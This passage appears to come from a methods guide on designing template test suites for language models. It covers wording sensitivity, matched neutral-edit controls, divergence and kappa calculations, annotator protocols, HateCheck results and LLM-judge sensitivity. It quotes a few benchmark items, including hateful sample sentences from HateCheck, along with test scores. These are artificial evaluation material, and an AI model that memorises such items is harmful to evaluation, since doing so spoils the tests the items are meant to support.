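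More recent models' answers still vary with the wording of a question, though less. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent wordings of the question. Each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the wordings. Four of the wordings ranked the models almost identically, while the fifth reversed 14.3% of the pairwise comparisons. A tester who used only one wording couldn't tell whether it was the one that gave a different ranking.

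Some of that variation occurs even when the wording stays the same. When the researchers sent the same question three times, 6.3% of the answers changed at least once. With three different wordings, 10.5% changed. A tester should therefore repeat some prompts unchanged to measure this baseline variation.

A bad template can also hide an ability. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes testing five reward models, which score other models' responses, on pairs of items from an ethics test. They scored between 0.417 and 0.585 with an unnatural template, about what guessing would give, and between 0.693 and 0.787 with an instruction that suited the task. Sometimes the main finding holds when the wording changes. In *Seeing Is Locating*, reversing the scale sharply increased GPT-6 Luna's refusals, but the intelligence ratings it did give stayed tightly bunched under every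 wording.

For a fixed number of questions, more wordings with fewer fillers work better. Gan and colleagues compared ways of dividing 200 responses per model. A single template gave an average error of 10.63 points relative to the score from all 360 templates. Spreading the responses over four conditions reduced the error to 6.28 points, nine reduced it to 3.80, and 18 to 1.85. The conditions also differed in the task, the tone and the role given to the model, so rewording alone would probably help less.

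Five wordings of each rule is a sensible minimum, though no study gives a number that suits every suite. Five may not be enough, because in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), each added paraphrase, up to the fifth, still produced new answers. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating how many rewordings an evaluation needs. A rougher approach is to score five wordings separately and write more if the scores are far apart. If the scores typically differ from their average by 12 points, the average of five is uncertain by about 5 points, and the average of 20 by about 3.

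Rewording only the instructions around the text takes less work. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) combined three headers, three instructions, three footers and two orders to produce 54 versions of every prompt. The researchers left the test items alone because rewriting them all by hand was impractical and a language model might have introduced its own biases. Cost still limited the experiment to three models. This method measures how much the wording of the instructions matters, but not whether a model understands "must" in a different sentence.

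For that, each wording has to be a separate template with its own critical and neutral edits. One template could be "It is compulsory for drivers to report injuries before leaving the depot", with a critical edit that changes "compulsory" to "optional". Two rules take 20 templates if each rule has five wordings and each wording has two versions, one that starts as a duty and one that starts as a freedom.

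## Adding neutral edits as a control

High sensitivity can mean that a model responds to the change in meaning that a critical edit makes, or only that it responds to any change of wording. To tell which, the tester needs to measure how often the same model changes its answer after a neutral edit of about the same size.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this comparison can matter. The researchers used 919 medical exam questions that describe a patient and ask about the diagnosis, leaving out any for which the patient's gender was medically relevant. They then swapped every gendered word, such as "he" for "she" and "male" for "female". An 8-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the swap. When the researchers left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. A gap that small could easily be due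 to chance, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show that the model diagnoses men and women differently.

A larger, 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference was statistically significant, so gender itself probably changed some answers, but far fewer than 7.4%.

An edit always changes more than the thing the tester cares about. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the wording of the input. Researchers in causal inference call this a compound treatment. A neutral edit changes only the wording, so it shows how much of the effect comes from the wording.

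### Building a matched baseline

Yang and colleagues used this idea to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions more than they influence those of human experts. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes/no questions about each patient: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or emergency department, and needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as "really" and exclamations. The method has five steps:

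1. Measure the size of the edit, as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it adds, removes or replaces, divided by the number in the original.
2. Paraphrase the original so that about the same share of tokens changes. GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases and had up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target.
3. Record the probability the model gives to each answer for the original, the edited text and the paraphrase.
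4. Calculate how far the edit moved these probabilities, and subtract how far the paraphrase moved them.
5. Test whether the average of these differences is above zero.

The second step matters because paraphrases that change more tokens cause more flips. On the question about managing at home, the smaller model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Comparing a one-word edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's effect, and comparing a long edit with a light paraphrase would overstate it.

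For a gender swap that changed one token out of 58, the matched paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache". Matching was much harder for long rewrites. When the edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases matched the edit closely enough, and all the others changed too little.

### Measuring a shift in the answer

A flip rate doesn't count changes that leave the most likely answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, for example, the answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 when the sets are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

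Let P be the answer probabilities for the original text, Q those for the edited text, and M the average of the two. The divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum, over the possible answers, of P × log₂(P/M). Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the question about a driver leaving the depot before reporting an injury:

| Version | "No" | "Yes" | Divergence from the original |
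|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("must report") | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Neutral edit | 80% | 20% | 0.014 |
| Critical edit ("may report") | 20% | 80% | 0.397 |

For the critical edit, M is 55% "no" and 45% "yes". The calculation is:

- KL(P‖M) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.45) = 0.422
- KL(Q‖M) = 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.45) = 0.372
- JSD = (0.422 + 0.372) / 2 = 0.397

The critical edit therefore moved the probabilities 0.383 further than the neutral edit did. The test in the fifth step uses one such difference for each original. If 100 differences average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20/√100 = 0.02, so the average is 2.5 standard errors above zero. An average that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the critical edit had no extra effect. Subtracting within each original also helps because texts that leave the model undecided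 under any wording add to both figures. In a template suite, the tester should first average the differences within each template.

This method needs the model's answer probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. A tester can instead ask each question several times and use the share of "yes" answers. Yang and colleagues did this in a separate check, with ten answers to each original and ten to each edited version. They shuffled the 20 answers between the two versions 10,000 times and recalculated the divergence each time to see how much random variation alone would produce.

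In this check, the edit had more effect than random variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. But in 12 of those 14, its effect was not significantly greater than that of a matched paraphrase on any measure. So repeating the unchanged prompt is not enough of a control. The two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

The main reanalysis of MedPerturb ran 120 tests, covering five measures of change (including the flip rate and the divergence), four edits, three questions and two models. Only five tests were significant after correcting for multiple tests. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller model, so none of the gender tests was significant. The five significant results may be slightly overstated, because many of the paraphrases for the colourful-language edit changed too few tokens.

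The choice of control made a large difference to the measured effect. On the question about managing at home, colourful language changed the smaller model's answer 17 percentage points more often than a matched paraphrase did, and 26 points more often than adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" did.

These results don't prove that gender has no effect on the models. A hundred patients is a small sample, and if some paraphrases accidentally changed the meaning, they made the baseline too high.

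### Checking that the method can find an effect

The method might have found so little because it is too strict. To test this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender again but asked "Is this patient male?", which turns the swap into a critical edit. The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. They also made the patient one year older, which should have no effect on the answer. For the smaller model, only one of the five measures showed a significant effect, and that effect barely reached significance.

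The method also found a known gender bias in a set of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models classified each of 4,472 people as a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5, which would reduce a 50% probability to about 38%. The models were usually far too confident for a shift of this size to change the answer, so the flip rate was only 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than with paraphrases. A tester who looked only at flips could have dismissed the bias as negligible.

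The biography test worked so well partly because it measured the direction of the change. The divergence measures only the size, so it can hide a consistent bias. Suppose paraphrases move the log-odds up by 1.5 in half the cases and down by 1.5 in the other half, while changing a person's race always moves them up by 1. The paraphrases produce larger changes, but only the change of race consistently favours one group.

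Yang and colleagues also re-examined a test of discrimination in which models make decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 comparisons between groups showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, but the significance tests ignored the direction of the effects, so they don't rule out a consistent bias.

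### How unstable models are

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made small spelling changes to French test questions by dropping apostrophes, removing accents or adding typing errors. Six models changed between 3.2% and 11.5% of their answers, but their accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. In the least stable model, Gemma-3-4B, gains and losses largely offset each other. After the heavier edits, 5.3% of its answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right, while the rest of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

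Yu and colleagues always took the most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain these flips. Most of the changes from right to wrong happened where the model's two most likely options had been nearly tied. Depending on the model and the number of edits, between 63% and 97% of them came from the quarter of correct answers with the smallest gap between those two options.

There is good evidence that these edits were neutral. The researchers excluded several edits that would turn one word into another, such as "d'eux" ("of them") into "deux" ("two"), and left all numbers unchanged. Two language models screened every item, and three people reviewed a random 5% along with the items that one of the models had failed or not judged properly. As a result, the researchers replaced only four of the 4,200 items.

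Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, found the same pattern in logic problems, using a different kind of neutral edit. They translated each problem into formal logic and changed one operator at a time, for example from "or" to "and". They kept an edit only if a solver confirmed that the final answer stayed the same. A language model then rewrote the sentence to match.

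In one set of 117 problems, 68 could be edited in this way. After the edits, Gemma3-27B went from wrong to right on six problems and from right to wrong on five, so 11 results changed but its score on the full set rose by only one problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, switched between right and wrong on 11.8% of the edited problems in this set, but on only 0.8% in an easier set about putting objects in order.

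The solver's results are strong evidence that the answers stayed the same, and human annotators accepted 89 of 90 rewritten sentences. But unlike paraphrases, these edits change the meaning of a premise. For example, "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" can become "to the left" if this doesn't change the answer. The model may then need a different chain of reasoning, which could be harder. Thatikonda and colleagues also don't report repeat runs of the unedited problems, so some of the flips may be random.

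Replacing words with synonyms seems to reduce models' accuracy more than changing the grammar. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), synonyms lowered the accuracy of 23 models by an average of 7.72 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Grammatical changes, such as from active to passive, lowered it by 1.64 points.

Part of the larger drop probably comes from bad synonyms. A language model did the rewriting, and the researchers report no human check of the results. In their example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The new phrase isn't the name of Maslow's theory, so even a model that can name the theory could reasonably be less likely to choose it. On a reading test, where Kostić and colleagues protected the words of the answer, scores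 fell by similar amounts after synonym changes (3.38 points) and grammar changes (2.72). The two tests differ in other ways too, but this suggests that damaged terms explain some of the drop on MMLU.

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared similar edits for models that solve problems in several steps, using about 11,150 edited questions across 68 combinations of model, task and set-up. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer 19.69 points more often than reordering the text, changing its layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. The gap was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations.

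The size of that gap is much less certain than its direction. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and only another small model checked that they didn't change the question. When a third model reviewed 1,486 of the second model's decisions, the two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Based on the third model's decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations. Zhang and Guo also tested a new model in the conditions where they expected a clear gap, and the gap was only about 1 point. Some of the 19.69 points may therefore come from rewrites that changed the question.

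Most of the models in these four studies are small or more than a year old, so testers should measure the instability of each model they test instead of using a published rate.

### Matching a neutral edit to a critical one

Yang and colleagues matched only the number of tokens changed. A template gives the designer enough control to match the position of the edit and the frequency of the new words as well. Frequency matters because an unusual word may disturb the model even when its meaning is right. Moving a phrase is also a weak control for replacing a word, since changes of grammar seem to cause less disruption than changes of vocabulary. For the rule "Drivers must report injuries before leaving the depot", reasonable matches would be:

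| Critical edit | Neutral edit | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| must → may | must → shall | "Shall" is rarer than "may" |
| must → need not | must → have to | "Need not" is rarer than "have to" |
| before → after | leaving → exiting | "Exiting" is rarer than "after" and comes one word later |

If the neutral wording is rarer than the critical wording, the control may be too strict and hide some of the model's real sensitivity; if it is more common, the control may be too lenient. Using two or three neutral edits for each critical edit makes the result depend less on one choice of word. The designer should write spares, because annotators will reject some neutral edits. For example, a few readers may take "shall" as a prediction.

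If a test suite already has neutral edits, the tester can still match them to the meaning-changing edits. Zhang and Guo sorted their edited questions into ten groups by the amount of text changed, then took equal numbers of neutral and meaning-changing edits from each group.

The simplest way to use the control is to subtract the rate of changed answers on neutral edits from the rate on critical edits. If a model changes its answer after 70% of critical edits and 10% of matched neutral edits, the difference is 60 points. If it changes its answer after 65% of the neutral edits instead, the difference is only 5 points, and the model's high sensitivity is mostly instability. The tester should still report sensitivity and invariance together, because very different pairs of rates can give the same difference.

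On yes/no questions, the excess slightly understates how often the model takes account of the edit, because instability can also reverse a correct change. Let r be the share of critical edits that the model takes into account, n the flip rate on neutral edits and c the flip rate on critical edits. If instability strikes at random, the answer changes when the model takes account of the edit and no random flip occurs, or when it ignores the edit and a random flip does occur:

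c = r(1 − n) + (1 − r)n, so r = (c − n) / (1 − 2n).

If c is 70% and n is 10%, r is 75%. This estimate is rough because flips are concentrated where the model is undecided, as Yu and colleagues found. Questions with more than two possible answers give better evidence, because the tester can see whether the model switched to the new correct answer or to another.

Thatikonda and colleagues' data show how useful the control can be. They made single edits to their logic problems, and some of these edits changed the correct answer. Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose by 3.6 points after edits that kept the answer and fell by 23.3 points after edits that changed it. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 0.1 and 22.7 points, respectively. Rewording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the large losses. But the problems whose answers changed may have become harder, and the two kinds of edit were available for different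 sets of problems (68 and 50). A template suite can avoid this second weakness by applying both kinds of edit to every original.

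## Checking the labels with human annotators

Even when a program computes the answers to both texts, the resulting labels can fail to match how people read them. Before testing any model, the designer needs people who didn't write the templates to check the intended labels, because wrong labels distort the scores. Suppose a model changes its answer after 90% of truly critical edits and 10% of neutral ones. If 15% of the pairs labelled critical are really neutral, its measured sensitivity will be 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 10%, or 78%. The labelling errors make the model look 12 points less sensitive than it is.

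*Yield* is the share of generated pairs whose intended label the annotators confirm. Some designers never measure it. For example, no annotators checked the labels in Baral's *LexFlip*.

### Separating the edit from the answer

Knowing whether an edit was made correctly isn't enough to tell whether it changed the answer. Otmakhova and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to edit existing test sets, therefore ran two rounds of annotation on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants.

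In the first round, annotators saw a description of the intended edit, the original text and the edited text, and judged whether the edit was correct. Under the instructions, they were to answer yes only if the edit matched its description and the result was fluent, grammatical and sensible. In one worked example from the instructions, the edit removes a suffix, changing "brightly" to "bright" in a sentence about a smile. The edit matches its description but makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the correct answer is no.

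Four people judged whether each edit matched its description. They also answered four control questions, in which the description belonged to a different kind of edit. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who accepted two of these or chose the same response too often. They kept an edit if most of the remaining annotators accepted it. The share of edits kept ranged from 93% for rewriting a text in a casual style to 50% for replacing a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix. For negation, it was 73%.

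In the second round, annotators did the task itself. For a film review, they decided whether the edited text was positive or negative, without knowing the label of the original. They could also choose "Neutral" (or "Not sure" in other tasks), and the researchers rejected texts that received either answer. The control questions were unedited texts with known labels. This round was necessary because negation changed the correct answer only about half the time.

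The two rounds cost 7,233 euros and produced about 6,800 usable texts. A template suite needs less first-round work because a program makes the edits. Someone only has to read a few examples from each template and confirm that they sound natural and that nothing else has changed. The second round should cover every text if the budget allows.

### A protocol for a template suite

For the suite of 1,200 texts about duties and freedoms, the second round could work like this:

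1. Show one text at a time, followed by its question: "Going only by this rule, is a driver with an injury to report allowed to leave the depot before reporting it?" The model should later get the same wording.
2. Offer four answers: "yes", "no", "the rule doesn't settle it" and "the rule doesn't make sense".
3. Hide the intended label, the kind of edit, the other versions of the text and any model's answer.
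4. Collect five answers to each text.
5. Confirm a text if at least four of the five people give the intended answer. Confirm a pair if both of its texts pass.
6. Drop the other pairs and report the yield for each kind of edit. If raw agreement on a kind of edit is below 75%, leave out the whole kind and report it as not measurable.

The designer should write down the last two rules before collecting any answers. Otherwise, the designer may be tempted to relax them to keep a favourite edit.

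Hiding the other versions matters because an annotator who sees "must" beside "may" knows exactly where to look, and the model doesn't get that help. The designer can divide the texts into six lists of 200, each with one version of every original, and give each list to a different group of five people. Each annotator will still see every template ten times with different fillers. At 20 seconds a text, each person would need a little over an hour. At £16 an hour, all 6,000 answers would cost about £530.

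If the instructions define "may" as giving the worker a free choice, high agreement will show only that the annotators followed them, not that ordinary readers understand "may" that way. The practice examples should therefore come from other templates and should not settle any reading that the suite depends on.

Annotators should check the originals first, because if an original fails, none of its five pairs can be used. Even if 95% of texts pass, only about 90% of pairs will have two confirmed texts, assuming failures are independent.

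### Raw agreement and kappa

Annotators sometimes agree by chance, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. *Fleiss' kappa* measures agreement among several annotators and corrects for this.

Suppose three annotators each judge the same ten pairs, deciding for each pair whether the edit changed the answer. All three say "changed" for six pairs and "unchanged" for two. For the last two pairs, two annotators say "changed" and one says "unchanged".

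Raw agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators give the same label to a pair. It is 1 for the eight unanimous pairs. For each split pair it is 1/3, because only one of the three possible couples of annotators agrees. The average is

P₀ = (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867.

The annotators gave 30 labels in all, of which 22 were "changed" and 8 were "unchanged". If they had picked labels at random in those proportions, the expected agreement would have been

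Pₑ = (22/30)² + (8/30)² = 0.609.

Kappa is the agreement above this baseline, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.867 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609) = 0.66.

Kappa (0.66) is lower than raw agreement (0.87) because raw agreement includes the matches expected by chance. The annotators' agreement exceeded the chance level by 0.258, out of a possible 0.391.

The baseline depends on how evenly the annotators used the two labels, so the same raw agreement can give very different kappas:

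| Unanimous "changed" | Unanimous "unchanged" | Split pairs | Raw agreement | Baseline | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2, one each way | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 2 | 2, both mostly "changed" | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0 | 2, both mostly "changed" | 0.87 | 0.88 | −0.07 |

In the last row, the annotators were unanimous on eight out of ten pairs, yet kappa is below zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes as a problem for all measures of this type. It affects critical-edit suites because nearly every label in a batch of good neutral edits should be "unchanged".

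In an extreme case from Chen and colleagues' study of LLM judges, raw agreement on 55 edits that made a sentence more formal was 0.976, but kappa was only 0.324. These figures imply that the annotators disagreed on just two of the 55 pairs. The researchers had set their threshold on raw agreement because a kappa threshold would have removed one of their cleanest kinds of edit.

Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, uses a baseline that shrinks as one label becomes dominant. With two labels, the baseline is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one label. AC1 is 0.85 for the last row of the table. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cautions against simply substituting AC1 for kappa, because it assumes a different model of chance and so measures something slightly different. Reporting raw agreement, kappa and the number of times annotators used each label lets readers judge the agreement for themselves.

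The protocol above mostly avoids the problem. Its annotators answer "yes" or "no" to single texts, and the suite has equal numbers of texts for each answer. Chance agreement is then close to 0.5, and kappa is roughly 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement.

### Where to set the bar

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), a test for systems that detect hate speech, required at least four out of five annotators to agree with each label. It began with 3,901 short texts, of which 3,495 came from 460 templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]." The slot is filled with one of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. The non-hateful texts are small edits of hateful ones, as when "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants".

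All ten annotators had labelled hate speech before. They trained for a week, which included 100 practice texts with individual feedback. Each then labelled about 2,000 texts as hateful or non-hateful, so every text had five labels. They could also flag a text as unrealistic, but no text got more than one flag.

The annotators' kappa was 0.93. At least four annotators confirmed the intended label for 3,879 texts, but not for the other 22. Röttger and colleagues removed those 22 and every other text from the same templates, 173 in total, which left 3,728 texts (95.6% of the original set). Removing only the 22 would have left fewer texts about some groups than about others. A failure with one filler also suggests that the template's wording may be flawed, so the same policy makes sense for a suite of critical edits.

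Agreement was very high partly because the researchers did not test kinds of hate speech on which there was no broad consensus, such as hateful jokes.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the templates to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and applied a stricter standard. Three native speakers labelled each text, and all three had to agree with the intended label. They could also answer "nonsensical", and the researchers excluded about 5% of the texts as a result, mostly because of translation errors or cultural mismatches. Kappa was 0.85, and 13,579 of 16,415 texts (83%) passed.

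Translation explains some of the difference from HateCheck, but the rule also lowers the yield. The table compares three rules, assuming that annotators make mistakes independently and confirm the label 95% of the time for clear texts and 50% of the time for ambiguous ones.

| Rule | Clear texts that pass | Ambiguous texts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 99% | 50% |
| Three of three | 86% | 13% |
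| Four of five | 98% | 19% |

A simple majority of three annotators accepts half of the ambiguous texts. Requiring all three to agree rejects most of them, but also rejects one clear text in seven. Requiring four out of five to agree rejects most ambiguous texts and few clear ones, so it is worth using two more annotators.

### Recent scores on HateCheck

The best of the four systems that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 and 2021 classified 76.6% of the texts correctly. The four newer language models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 for *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) had balanced accuracies between 95.3% and 96.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful texts. Texts that quote hate speech to condemn it are among the hardest to classify. Llama-3 misclassified 94% of them in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*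 (2025), while MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 16% in Wang and Song's test.

Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about the labels. All four models misclassified the same 26 texts, but if their errors were unrelated, they would have shared only about three. In 24 of the 26, the abuse is aimed at an individual or at something other than a protected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these texts non-hateful because its definition covers only attacks on protected groups. The standard prompt did not give the models that definition. A tester can avoid many such disagreements by giving the model the same instructions the annotators received.

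Written instructions may still leave gaps that people fill without noticing. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to the prompt, one model, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 hateful texts about immigrants that it had previously caught. Its stated reason was that the definition's list of protected groups does not mention immigrants. The list does include "national or ethnic origins", and Röttger and colleagues had counted immigrants under national origin.

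Despite high overall scores, the models' errors also depended on the fillers. Wang and Song compared hateful texts that were identical except for the group. Hy4 missed those about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classed the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce either gap. The annotators had confirmed the label for every group, so a bad template can't explain the difference.

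### Annotating subtler edits

In their study of LLM judges, Chen and colleagues asked whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. That is harder to judge than whether a short text is hateful, which most readers can easily tell.

The critical edits fell into two groups. *Scope* edits extend a claim to more situations, as when "in this basin" becomes "in all basins". *Strength* edits make the claim firmer without extending it, as when "may reduce noise" becomes "reduces noise". Five kinds of neutral edit changed only the formatting, word order, formality or length.

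One language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked, among other things, that the facts had not changed. Human annotators decided whether an edited sentence claimed too much, because a model might miss the same overclaims as the judges.

Three annotators labelled all 478 pairs. They saw the two sentences of each pair in random order, along with the evidence, and chose one of four options: the first sentence claims more than the evidence supports, the second does, neither does, or it is impossible to tell. They did not know which sentence was the original, what the edit was for, or any model's output for it. Chen and colleagues mixed the neutral pairs with the critical ones, because an annotator who recognised a neutral batch could guess the answers.

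The annotators also had to say whether the two sentences stated the same facts, and to quote the wording that was too strong. The quotations showed the researchers what a disagreement was about. But the software rejected correct labels when an annotator typed a plain hyphen in a quotation in place of a special one.

The majority vote of three annotators decided each label. Raw agreement was 0.852 and kappa was 0.776, and all three annotators gave different answers for only two pairs. The researchers had set a minimum raw agreement of 0.75 in advance and applied it to each kind of edit. The last column of the table gives the average share of confirmed pairs on which the LLM judges later changed their verdict.

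| Edit | Group | Pairs | Agreement | Yield | Judges' verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to a related field | Scope | 25 | 0.973 | 100% | 44.5% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 42 | 0.857 | 81% | 29.9% |
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | 32 | 0.958 | 97% | 44.5% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Scope | 45 | 0.852 | 58% | 35.8% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 35 | 0.867 | 94% | 37.9% |
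| Remove a hedge | Strength | 58 | 0.851 | 83% | 21.0% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 51 | 0.948 | 96% | 23.5% |
| Change the formatting | Neutral | 20 | 1.000 | 100% | 2.9% |
| Make the wording more formal | Neutral | 55 | 0.976 | 98% | 5.3% |
| Reorder the clauses | Neutral | 23 | 0.971 | 96% | 8.4% |
| Restate something already named | Neutral | 33 | 0.404 | Excluded | – |
| Pad with extra words | Neutral | 59 | 0.689 | Excluded | – |

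Low agreement between annotators and a low share of confirmed edits are separate problems. The annotators agreed fairly well about the edits that turned one observation into a general fact, but they confirmed only 58% of them. In most of the other cases, they agreed that the edit had not made the sentence claim too much. The idea behind the edit was clear enough, but the model that wrote the edits often failed to carry it out. For restatements, agreement was low, which shows that readers had different views of what the edit does.

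The table also shows why the threshold should apply to each kind of edit separately. Average agreement across all the neutral edits was 0.789, well above the threshold, even though agreement on restatements was only 0.404.

The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 critical pairs, a yield of 85%. Only 96 of the 190 neutral pairs were usable, almost entirely because two kinds were excluded. Chen and colleagues recommend printing yields beside the models' scores. If annotators reject many edits of one kind, the remaining edits have passed a stricter filter and may be easier for a model to notice.

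### Repairing the padding edits

Both excluded kinds of edit made the sentence longer, and they had two separate faults. The first was that the model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim that isn't in the evidence. For 31 of the first 46 lengthened sentences, the majority of annotators judged that one version claimed more than the evidence supported.

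Chen and colleagues revised the model's instructions three times without success. They then wrote a list of forbidden phrases and had a program reject any edit that contained one. With the same annotators and a new batch of 46, the number fell to five. A designer can use a similar list for any neutral edit that adds words.

Agreement instead fell from 0.601 to 0.572, because the padding phrases had been masking the second fault, the dispute described earlier over whether a more precise name for something changes what the sentence claims. The annotators' instructions did not cover this. The researchers later added a rule but left the existing labels alone. Relabelling the pairs to fit the new rule would have produced agreement without showing that readers shared the interpretation.

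### What the judges missed

Chen and colleagues gave the confirmed pairs to seven LLM judges, which graded the sentences on a scale. The researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 90% or more, so that instability could not be mistaken for sensitivity.

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of neutral edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of critical ones. That is about 26 points above the 5.5% of verdicts that changed after neutral edits. We can therefore infer little about sensitivity from high invariance, and Chen and colleagues also prove that neither score limits the other.

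Average sensitivity was 38.3% for scope edits and 26.2% for strength edits. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, though one by only 0.3 points. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the original sentences, the average gap stayed between 5.2 and 18.9 points. The gap was slightly larger, at 12.5 points, on the pairs where all three annotators agreed, so doubtful labels don't seem to explain it. The size of the edits doesn't seem to explain it either, since the typical change in length was about 5% in both groups.

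The division into scope and strength edits is still rough. The judges noticed a missing condition, which counts as a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues found that a different grouping, chosen after they had seen the results, fitted the differences between edits somewhat better. The scores for individual edits are probably more useful to a designer than either grouping. Judges were worst at noticing a missing hedge, perhaps because this edit adds no new word to draw attention to the change.

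The judges' sensitivity also varied widely, from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku gave the same grade to a repeated item only 41% of the time, but its invariance of 91.7% limits how much of its sensitivity could be noise. Most of the seven judges are small, cheap models, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest judges now available.

### Correct labels that a program can guess

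Developers often validate an LLM judge by measuring how well it agrees with the labels in a public data set. Chen and colleagues tested whether such agreement requires any understanding. They trained simple programs to predict the labels in five popular sets from surface cues. One program used only the response's length, another used ten measurements, such as the number of digits and the frequency of hedging words, and a third used short strings of characters.

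Four of the sets ask which of two responses is better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best program did better than that on all four:

| Data set | Source of the labels | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | The designers' choice of the better response | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | The designers' choice of the better response | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | The designers' choice of the better response | 54.7% |
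| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as 55% to 67% of the labels in five sets, but the range covers only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses and has no comparable figure. Strings of characters can also carry a little meaning, which may make the surface cues look slightly stronger than they are.

A judge that agrees with 67% of MT-Bench's votes therefore does no better than a program that can't follow an argument. To interpret a judge's agreement, a tester needs to know how well surface cues predict the same labels and how often people agree with them. If surface cues predict 67% and people agree with 80%, for example, only the 13 points between them can reflect the judge's understanding of the responses.

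The labels that were easiest to predict came from people, so human annotation does not protect against surface cues. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the voters preferred longer answers for their length or because those answers were better. Either way, annotators can confirm that a label is correct without noticing that a much simpler rule also predicts it.

Trying to remove a cue can create a new one. RewardBench required the better response to be no longer than the worse one, so the rule "choose the shorter response" is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, the hardest set to predict, combines every pair of responses with three levels of style, so style is a much weaker clue to which one is better. This is similar to the earlier advice to pair "not" with both answers.

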